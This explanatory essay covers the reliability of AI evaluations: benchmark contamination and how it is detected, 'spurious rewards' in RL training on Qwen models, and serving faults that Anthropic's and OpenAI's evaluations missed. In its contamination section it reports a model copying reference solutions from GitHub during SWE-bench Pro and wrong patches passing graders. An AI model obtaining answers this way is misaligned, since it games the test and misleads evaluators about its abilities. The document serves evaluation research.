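Contamination raises a score, and tests that reject correct work lower it. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which 100 have tests so strict that they reject every correct repair. Model A can correctly fix 70% of the issues in each group, the fair tasks and the strict ones. It passes 280 of the 400 fair tasks and none of the strict ones, for a score of 56%. Now suppose it has also memorized the answers to 70 fair tasks that it couldn't otherwise solve. Its score rises to 350 out of 500, or 70%.

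Model A's score is exactly right, but 140 of the grades behind it are misleading because it gets credit for 70 issues it can't fix and none for 70 it can. Model B can fix 80% of the issues and has memorized nothing.

| Version of the benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 70% | 64% |
| Strict tests repaired | 84% | 80% |
| Memorized answers removed | 56% | 64% |
| Both faults corrected | 70% | 80% |

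Correcting only one fault makes Model A's score less accurate. The score is 14 points too high if the developers repair only the strict tests, and 14 points too low if they remove only the memorized answers. The published benchmark also ranks the worse model first.

The two faults can interact. A strict test demands a detail that the issue doesn't state, as in the `edit_only` task, so a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that only writes good code. Such tasks can serve as a crude test for contamination, because a model that passes many of them was probably trained on the answers.

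Scores also rise when wrong patches pass the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the grader runs only the test files that the original developer changed, so a patch that breaks something else can pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which, on average, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

### Methods for detecting contamination

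The most direct way to detect contamination is to search for text overlap between the benchmark and the training data. This requires access to the data, which most companies keep private, and it misses paraphrased or translated questions. Outsiders can instead compare a model's answers with the reference answers. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between successful patches and the original ones on its own coding tasks, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination.

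High similarity to the original repair isn't conclusive either. On another coding benchmark, *DDBench* (2026) found that 160 of 204 successful patches shared at least one line with the original repair, but two programmers who fix the same bug may well write the same line. Wu and colleagues also point out that a model can remember how a repair works and still write it differently.

A canary string is a unique random sequence that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can filter out any document that contains it, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary strings and password protection for published benchmarks. Both depend on cooperation, and the filter misses copies of the questions that leave out the string. Neither would have kept the SWE-bench answers out of training data, because the fixes were in public projects before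 the benchmark existed.

Membership inference uses the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which tend to be unusually high for text it has memorized. One version, CoDeC, places other examples from the same benchmark before a question. According to *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), these examples usually make a model more confident about new text but less confident about memorized text, because they disrupt its recall. The contamination score is the share of questions on which confidence falls. The method can't be used when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities.

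BenchChecker, the tool built by Wu and colleagues, needs only the model's text output and the project's public history. It first gives the model the beginnings of code fragments that are common in one project, rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. If a model that has never seen the project completes a fragment with probability $P_0$, the chance of at least $k$ successes in $n$ attempts is

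$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}\,(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

With $P_0 = 0.1$, 6 successes in 20 attempts have a probability of about 0.01, which is good evidence that the model trained on the project. The formula assumes independent attempts, but fragments from one project often resemble each other. BenchChecker then checks whether the repair was in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. On three models with known training data, it ranked a contaminated task above a clean one about 90% of the time. Its result shows only whether the repair was probably in the training data, not whether the model memorized it.

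Another method is to cut off a question and ask the model to complete it. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) used this on medical questions and measured how closely each completion matched the missing text. OpenAI's models had median similarities of 20–25%, while some open models reproduced certain questions with over 95% of the characters correct. Researchers have used the same idea to test whether Qwen2.5 models had memorized the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. A close match is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, but a poor match is weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

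Testers can check whether a model has memorized a programming task by asking it which file needs changing, but the model may also guess correctly. In figures cited by *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on tasks from elsewhere. Taken alone, the 76% would greatly overstate how much the models had memorized. *Cross-Context Verification* itself proposes asking for a solution in several separate sessions, because memorized answers should vary less than new ones. This method may give false alarms when a bug has only one obvious fix.

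### Rewritten tests and new problems

Researchers can also test for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in a benchmark. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k to match GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Several families of models scored lower on GSM1k, which suggested that they had partly memorized GSM8K, while the best models of the time scored about the same on both. The method requires careful human work, and if the new questions happen to be harder, an uncontaminated model will also score lower.

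A twin can also miss some kinds of contamination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model trained on 10,000 GSM8K-style problems may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern. Such a model would do equally well on a twin in the same style. Rewording the original questions is even less reliable. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that still gave the right answer when the question was reduced to a few keywords.

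In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made altered copies of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. Rewording the issues had almost no effect on the scores of two of the three models tested at each step, while renaming lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in all three.

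To check whether the changes had simply made the tasks harder, the researchers applied them to 110 tasks published after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. That model scored 17.27% with or without the changes. The control is useful but small, because the model solved only 19 tasks, and a loss in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five. Renaming also makes legitimate knowledge less useful. A model that knows Django well, like a human programmer who does, can find its way around the project faster when the files have their usual names. The fall in scores therefore probably overstates how many points came from memorized answers.

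Testing a model on problems published after its training cutoff avoids most of these difficulties, but it requires an accurate cutoff date and a steady supply of new tasks, since later models may have trained on the existing ones. Differences in difficulty also make it hard to measure contamination by comparing scores on old and new tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% on the newer tasks, but the newer tasks may be harder.

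In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing results on older and newer issues. Given the files that needed changing, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of issues from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones. The researchers found the similar rates reassuring. But models solved so few tasks at the time that the comparison could have detected only a large effect, and later models trained on newer copies of the same projects.

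None of these methods detects answers that a model finds during the test. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that 32.67% of successfully resolved issues in the original SWE-bench had the solution in the issue report or its comments. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found models reading the original fix in a project's stored history. On SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Testers can prevent such copying by removing the stored history and restricting network access.

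### Whether the ranking of models survives

Many people use benchmarks only to choose between models, and contamination might not matter to them if it raised every score equally. In general, a better model A keeps its place above model B as long as

$$a_A - a_B > c_B - c_A$$

where $a$ is a model's true score and $c$ is the number of points it gains from contamination. The ranking survives if contamination affects the models similarly or if the better model is far ahead.

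Some evidence suggests that contamination affects different models similarly. The projects behind SWE-bench are public, and OpenAI found signs of memorization in models from three companies. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept its large lead over GPT-5.4-mini, which was 26.0 points on the original tasks and 31.2 on the rewritten ones.

Smaller gaps between models are less reliable. GPT-5.4-mini led GPT-5.1 by 46.8% to 44.6% on the original tasks but trailed it by 35.6% to 36.2% on the rewritten ones. With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two points, so neither result clearly shows which model is better. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks that found only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many published rankings may therefore depend on differences too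 small to trust, even without contamination.

The effect of contamination also varies between models. When Wu and colleagues removed the contaminated tasks, the ten leading submissions lost more than 20% of their original success rate on medium-difficulty tasks. The loss shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better generalization. If they are right, the published scores understate progress over those years. OpenAI argues that recent gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, in which case the scores overstate progress. The BenchChecker result is more direct evidence on this point because it measures a change in scores, which OpenAI's questioning of the models did not.

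Faulty tests can also change rankings. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that 28 of the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified would change rank, by up to 10 places, if every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as correct. They treat the added points as an upper bound. When leaderboard scores are close together, a small change in score can move a model several places.

Even a stable ranking is not enough for every purpose. A company deciding whether to let a model repair software unsupervised needs to know how often the model succeeds, not just whether it beats its rivals. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions about safety and deployment, which depend on what a model can do. An error that added 15 points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but could lead either company to the wrong decision.

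## Random rewards that appeared to teach mathematics

Researchers also use benchmarks to judge training methods. They test a model, train it, test it again, and credit the method with the gain. A flaw in the benchmark may affect the two scores differently, even though the same model is tested both times. In June 2025, researchers reported that a model had gained 21 points on a mathematics benchmark after training on rewards assigned at random.

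### Six rewards for the same model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. They compared different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| Reward | Answers that earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those matching the right answer | 29.1 |
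| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| One question | Those matching the right answer to a single training question | 26.0 |
| Incorrect | Those matching a wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

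The gain from rewarding incorrect answers is easier to explain than the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favored largely sound reasoning. A random reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, yet accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, with 16 answers to each question, only about one question in a batch of 64 produced any gradient.

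A benchmark may therefore fail to reveal a broken checker. If a checker began marking answers at random, mean reward would stay flat, but a rising benchmark score could still convince the team that training was working.

The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards. With random or incorrect rewards, Llama models improved little or got worse. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the mathematics model, clearly improved with every reward except the random one.

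The age of the test also mattered. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### How clipping can give a random reward a direction

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so without clipping, random rewards raise and lower each token's probability equally on average. If most rewarded answers are correct, most penalized ones are too, because the rewards are assigned at random.

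Clipping can upset this balance once the policy has moved away from the one that wrote the answers. Suppose earlier updates have raised a token's importance-sampling ratio $\rho$ above $1+\varepsilon$. If the token's advantage is positive, clipping removes its gradient. If the advantage is negative, the gradient remains and pushes the token's probability down. Below $1-\varepsilon$ the opposite happens, and only the upward push remains. With $\mu$ as the probability of a positive advantage times its average size, the expected gradient is

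$$\begin{cases}\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

So far this only pulls a token back toward its old probability. The bias arises because no probability can exceed 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits are:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Can the token pass the upper limit? |
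|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 | Yes |

A token that was already likely can receive the upward correction but never the downward one. Over many updates, the policy should therefore do more of what it already tended to do.

To test this, Shao and colleagues switched clipping off. In other runs, they changed the batch sizes so that each batch gave only one update, which keeps every ratio at 1. With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points. Without it, they found no reliable improvement over 650 steps, although accuracy rose or fell by chance in some runs.

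This model reasoned in code more often after training with random rewards. Python appeared in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers before training and in up to 95.6% afterward. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote the supposed output itself. Before training, it got 60.9% of the answers containing Python right but only 28.0% of the others. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but that does not fit the overall score of 49.4%.)

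Results from one random-reward run after 150 steps support this explanation. On questions where the model had switched from prose to code, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. Where it used code both before and after training, accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" also produced much of the gain without training, raising its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

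More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain. If the model had used code for every answer, with its original accuracy on code answers, it would have scored 60.9%, below the 70.8% it reached with random rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers only if they contained no Python still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before.

### Replications with and without clipping

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found further evidence that the training algorithm was responsible. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with RLOO and REBEL, two methods designed to follow the true gradient of expected reward, accuracy stayed flat. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also tested GRPO on a problem without language or mathematics, in which two options had the same average reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever option was more likely at the start, while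 plain REINFORCE did not.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) concluded instead that the correction made by clipping was too small to teach the model anything. In its runs with the same model, accuracy often rose with clipping off and sometimes fell with it on. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the paper calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction.

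A bias from clipping could still matter even if it is much smaller than the noise in each update. Under random rewards, the unclipped part of the update is noise that points in a different direction each time, so its sum over $n$ updates grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, while a steady bias grows as $n$. A bias one-seventeenth as large as the noise would catch up after $17^2$, or about 290, updates, and these runs lasted hundreds of steps. The conflicting runs are a stronger objection to the clipping explanation, but results vary so much between seeds that it would take many more runs to show whether clipping raises accuracy on average.

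The original paper left the exact mechanism to future work. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues offer clipping bias as the explanation with more confidence than is justified, given that these experiments disagree.

### Evidence that the model had seen the test

In July 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers. They gave models the first 60% of each question and measured how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

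| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the Qwen models, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. If Qwen had been able to guess how mathematics questions end, that ability should have carried over at least in part to the newer benchmark. The sharp drop is therefore strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data.

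Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems by computer to test whether random rewards would work on questions that no model could have memorized. Each problem was a calculation with a set number of steps that combined integers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step calculations.

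The answers often had many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost never have been given. Instead, the correct reward for an answer $a$ when the true value was $b$ was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 10.5 when the true value is 10 earns about 0.73.

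With this reward, performance improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and the gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding the opposite of correctness made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination rather than mathematical strength. The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve every skill, but newness isn't the only difference between the arithmetic problems and MATH-500. The arithmetic problems don't require the model to interpret a question or choose a method, so a habit such as setting out a solution in code may help less. A closer test would use newly written problems that resemble those in MATH-500.

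### What each explanation accounts for

The two explanations are compatible, and Wu and colleagues use the clipping argument themselves. The tokens of a memorized answer start with high probabilities, so clipping favors them. In the ten-step calculations, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, and clipping did not favor it.

Clipping could explain how a meaningless reward changes a model consistently, and why RLOO and REBEL did not show the effect. Contamination could also help explain why gains were large on older tests and small on AIME 2025. It does not explain why Qwen2.5-7B, which could complete a fifth of the truncated MATH-500 questions, did not clearly improve with random rewards. The code explanation fits that model better, because Qwen2.5-7B wrote Python in 92.2% of its answers but was right less often with Python than without it, so strengthening the habit would not have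 helped.

The mathematics model may have memorized some methods as well as answers. Shao and colleagues report that it remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, which memorized answers can't explain. But it stopped using code when they retold the questions as different stories. They guess that the model's pretraining data contained many mathematics problems solved with code.

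Chen and colleagues argue that a model's strength matters more than contamination. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its gradients exploded around step 150. A version with clipping also improved. These results show that the effect is not limited to Qwen, but they don't rule out contamination, because both the original Llama model and the model it imitated showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500. Their other example, QwQ-32B, comes from the Qwen developers.

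Their theory of why stronger models benefit has a gap too. If $n_c$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, accurate rewards give the correct answers a total advantage, before scaling, of

$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right)$$

According to Chen and colleagues, random rewards reduce this total by an average of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which is equal to the total itself. Random rewards therefore don't favor correct answers on average, however strong the model is. The theory may explain why strong models fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

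*Mirage or Method?* (2025) more broadly links surprising results of this kind to how well the model could already do the task, as measured by pass@k. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the network that it says switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked. The model may have got some of those right because it changed its format or used code.

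*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the cause unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But it concludes that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may have come from measuring the starting score too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official results and standardized tests. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low, probably because of ordinary choices such as the prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit and the way the grader extracted answers.

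Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, *Spurious Rewards*, gives a corrected starting score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows the gains recalculated from that score and compares each final score with the random-reward run's.

| Reward | Gain over 64.3% (points) | Difference from random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14.2 | 7.7 |
| Majority vote | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| One question | 11.1 | 4.6 |
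| Incorrect | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Random | 6.5 | 0 |
| Format | −1.1 | −7.6 |

The middle column is a rough estimate, because the trained models might also have scored higher under the better test settings. Even so, it suggests that the model learned little from the format reward except how to present its answers.

The model was very sensitive to its prompt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers found an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did.

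### Controls for claims about training

A rise in score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers also train with a meaningless reward and test their methods on several model families. The random-reward run shows how much of the gain comes from the algorithm and the test format. In this case, correct rewards added 29.1 points, 21.4 of which would have appeared with random rewards.

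The remaining 7.7 points may understate the benefit of correct rewards, because both runs get credit for recalled answers on a contaminated test. The difference between correct and random rewards was much clearer on the new arithmetic problems. A clean test is therefore needed to judge a good reward fairly as well as to detect a bad one. Testing several model families then shows whether the result depends on one model's particular behavior.

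The random-reward control needs several seeds because a single run's score might rise or fall by chance, making the real reward look worse or better than it is. Each run in the original study took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so three control runs would add about three days on the same hardware.

Shao and colleagues retested two published methods on ten models: training on a single question, and test-time reinforcement learning, which trains on the test questions themselves and rewards agreement with the model's majority answer. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often produced no gain on other models. The retest of single-question training left out a term that encourages varied answers, so it was not an exact replication. In that retest, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on MATH-500, while the model trained by the method's original developers scored 71.2%.

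Three of the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues examined use methods that reward a model for its own confidence. In several of the seven, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured correctly. But Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not train any models with random rewards, so they could show that a reported gain was too large, but not how much of the remaining gain came from the reward.

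## Three serving faults that Claude's evaluations missed in 2025

A benchmark score describes a model as it ran on the tester's equipment. Users reach the model through a company's serving system, which can make answers worse even when the model's weights are sound. In August and September 2025, three faults of this kind degraded some answers from Anthropic's Claude models. The company's evaluations missed all three, and its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why.

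### From trained weights to an answer

When a user sends a message, a router picks a server to handle it. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's API or the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of hardware needs its own optimized code, which on TPUs comes from a compiler called XLA. The same weights can therefore give slightly different probabilities on different hardware, as with the two engines in reinforcement learning.

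The server avoids nonsense by picking each next token with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose the candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.99, the server keeps the first three. If a bug removes the top candidate, the server samples from the other two, and a token that should appear about 6% of the time appears about 67% of the time.

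### Misrouted requests, corrupted text and a missing token

| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Dropped top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Platforms | Anthropic's API, Bedrock, a trace on Vertex AI | Anthropic's API, on TPUs | Anthropic's API, on TPUs |
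| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| Fix | Deployed from September 4 | Rolled back by September 2 | Rolled back on September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and September 12 (Opus 3) |

The router mistakenly sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of one million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.) These servers gave worse answers to those requests, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. On August 29, a routine change to how the system spread its load sent many more short requests there. The share of requests misrouted peaked two days later. It never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

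These percentages understate how many people noticed. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next requests usually went there too.

The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The software developer Willison quotes an early notice in which Anthropic reported degraded answers from Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28 and said it had rolled back an update to the software that runs the model. The dates match this fault. If the notice describes the same fault, Anthropic fixed it for Opus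 4.1 five days before fixing it for Sonnet 4.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to a more precise 32-bit format, so different operations could produce different results for which token was most likely. For example, if the best token has a probability of 0.4010, BF16 rounds it to 0.4004. If one operation then finds a maximum of 0.4010 and another searches the rounded probabilities for a token at least that likely, the search finds nothing.

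Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in the approximate top-k operation the servers used. This operation finds the $k$ most likely tokens quickly but can make mistakes among the least likely of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

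The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. On TPUs, its behavior depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than before.

### Why the evaluations and staged releases showed nothing

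Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests. Engineers also spot-checked the change and deployed it to a small "canary" group first. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. These missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A model that repairs its own errors can hide a serving fault from a benchmark. Suppose a programming task takes 20 steps, a serving fault causes an error in 2% of steps, and the model repairs 95% of those errors. About 33% of tasks then contain at least one error, but only 2% fail because of one. For a model that normally solves 80% of tasks, the score falls by about 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error on a 500-task benchmark. Users would still notice the extra time and the odd text. Counting repaired errors would make the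 fault much easier to detect than looking at the final score alone.

A fault that affects 1% of all requests affects only about 1% of those in the canary group. A canary release can also miss interactions between changes. The misrouting became serious because of a load-balancing change that did not alter the model. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that change.

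These faults also produced none of the errors that ordinary monitoring detects. Gateways switch to another provider when one fails, but Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that they record a valid but worse answer as a success. Anthropic responded much faster when about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to return errors on June 16, 2026. According to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the problem began at 17:23 UTC, the company posted a notice six minutes later, and it was over by 19:20. The misrouting of 2025 lasted 30 days before the first fix.

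### How an average dilutes a fault, and how splitting it helps

If a share $f$ of requests is affected and their success rate drops by $d$ percentage points, the overall rate drops by only $f\,d$. If 1% of requests fall from 80% to 40% success, the overall rate falls by 0.4 points:

$$0.99\times 80\% + 0.01\times 40\% = 79.6\%$$

Anthropic did not publish how much misrouting lowered Sonnet 4's rate on the affected requests. If the drop was the same 40 points, the initial misrouting of 0.8% of requests would have lowered the overall rate by 0.32 points, and the peak of 16% would have lowered it by 6.4 points. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an outside tracker that runs 50 programming tasks a day and can detect only declines of about 13.8 points or more. Even with 1,400 tasks, the decline must be at least 2.3 points for the tracker to detect it.

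Suppose instead that a company sends 10,000 test questions through its production system and splits the results by the path each one took.

| Questions | Number | Normal success | Success with the fault | Drop in points | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 80% | 79.6% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sound path | 9,900 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Faulty path | 100 | 80% | 40% | 40 | 4 |

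The drop in the overall rate is no larger than the noise, but the drop on the faulty path is ten times the noise, even though only 100 questions took that path. In general, isolating an affected group that makes up a fraction $f$ of the questions makes the drop $1/f$ times larger and the noise only $1/\sqrt{f}$ times larger, so the ratio of drop to noise becomes $1/\sqrt{f}$ times larger.

Splitting the results works only if the split matches the fault. Grouping them by country would dilute the misrouting as much as before. Grouping them by server type would help, but the long-context servers also handled long requests that belonged there, so the best split would use both server type and request length. The top-k fault would have required a split by batch size. Trying every split would also produce false alarms. Three kinds of hardware, three platforms and six models give 54 groups, and at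 the usual 5% significance level, two or three of them would trigger a false alarm in each round of tests.

Simpler checks that don't judge the answers could have caught two of the faults. The misrouting broke an invariant, since a short request should never reach a long-context server. Anthropic later calculated that 0.8% of requests had done so, so it had the necessary records. A second invariant is that top-p sampling must always keep the most likely token. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was incidental in both cases. However, the sampling check would have needed care, because adding code around the faulty operation could make the bug disappear.

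### What user reports contributed

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month because the complaints persisted and increased. By then, the faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

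Sticky routing probably made the reports more contradictory. Imagine 100 users who each send 10 requests, of which the router misdirects 1%. If it misdirected requests independently, about 10 users would get one bad answer each. If it always kept a user on the same server, one user would get 10 bad answers and the other 99 would get none. The error rate is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing one user would be sure the model had deteriorated and the others would disagree.

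Anthropic's privacy controls also limit engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not simply read the failing ones. Even a few submitted examples were therefore valuable, because they gave engineers something to reproduce. Anthropic also learned from user reports how far the top-k bug had spread. It had already rolled the bug back for Haiku 3.5 when users reported similar symptoms in Opus 3, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, added Opus 3 on September 12.

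### Anthropic's changes and the investigations that followed

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. An evaluation can detect a routing mistake only if it enters the system the way users' requests do, rather than going directly to a chosen server. The company also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

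OpenAI similarly investigated its programming assistant, Codex, that autumn after users complained. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the company's own use nor its top-line metrics had shown a problem. The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which it removed. A separate analysis of user retention gave this finding some support. The case is good evidence that splitting results by hardware can reveal problems in practice, although the team did so only after users had complained.

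The team also changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that produced the answer. They found a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, much as Claude had done. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions. But they found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline.

A user later found a fault that this investigation had missed. A security change in the Codex program had stopped some settings, including the locations of software libraries, from reaching the programs it launched. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) dates the first affected version, 0.43.0, to October 1, 2025. OpenAI's evaluations covered every version from 0.40 onward, including versions from before and after the change. The evaluations may have missed the fault because the test machines did not depend on the missing settings, which mattered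 mainly to programs that use graphics processors. The user reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with a way to reproduce the fault.

Anthropic had another such episode in spring 2026. Its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The API was unaffected, so testing it continuously would not have shown the problem.

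- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence, so this was a misjudgment of what users wanted rather than a failure of measurement. It reversed the decision on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model forgot why it had taken earlier actions. The fault lasted until April 10.
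- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced coding quality. It removed the instruction four days later.

The reasoning bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. An evaluation that runs each task without a break would never leave a session idle for an hour, and an unrelated display change hid the bug in most of the staff's own sessions. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set that engineers ran later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has more of its staff use the public version.

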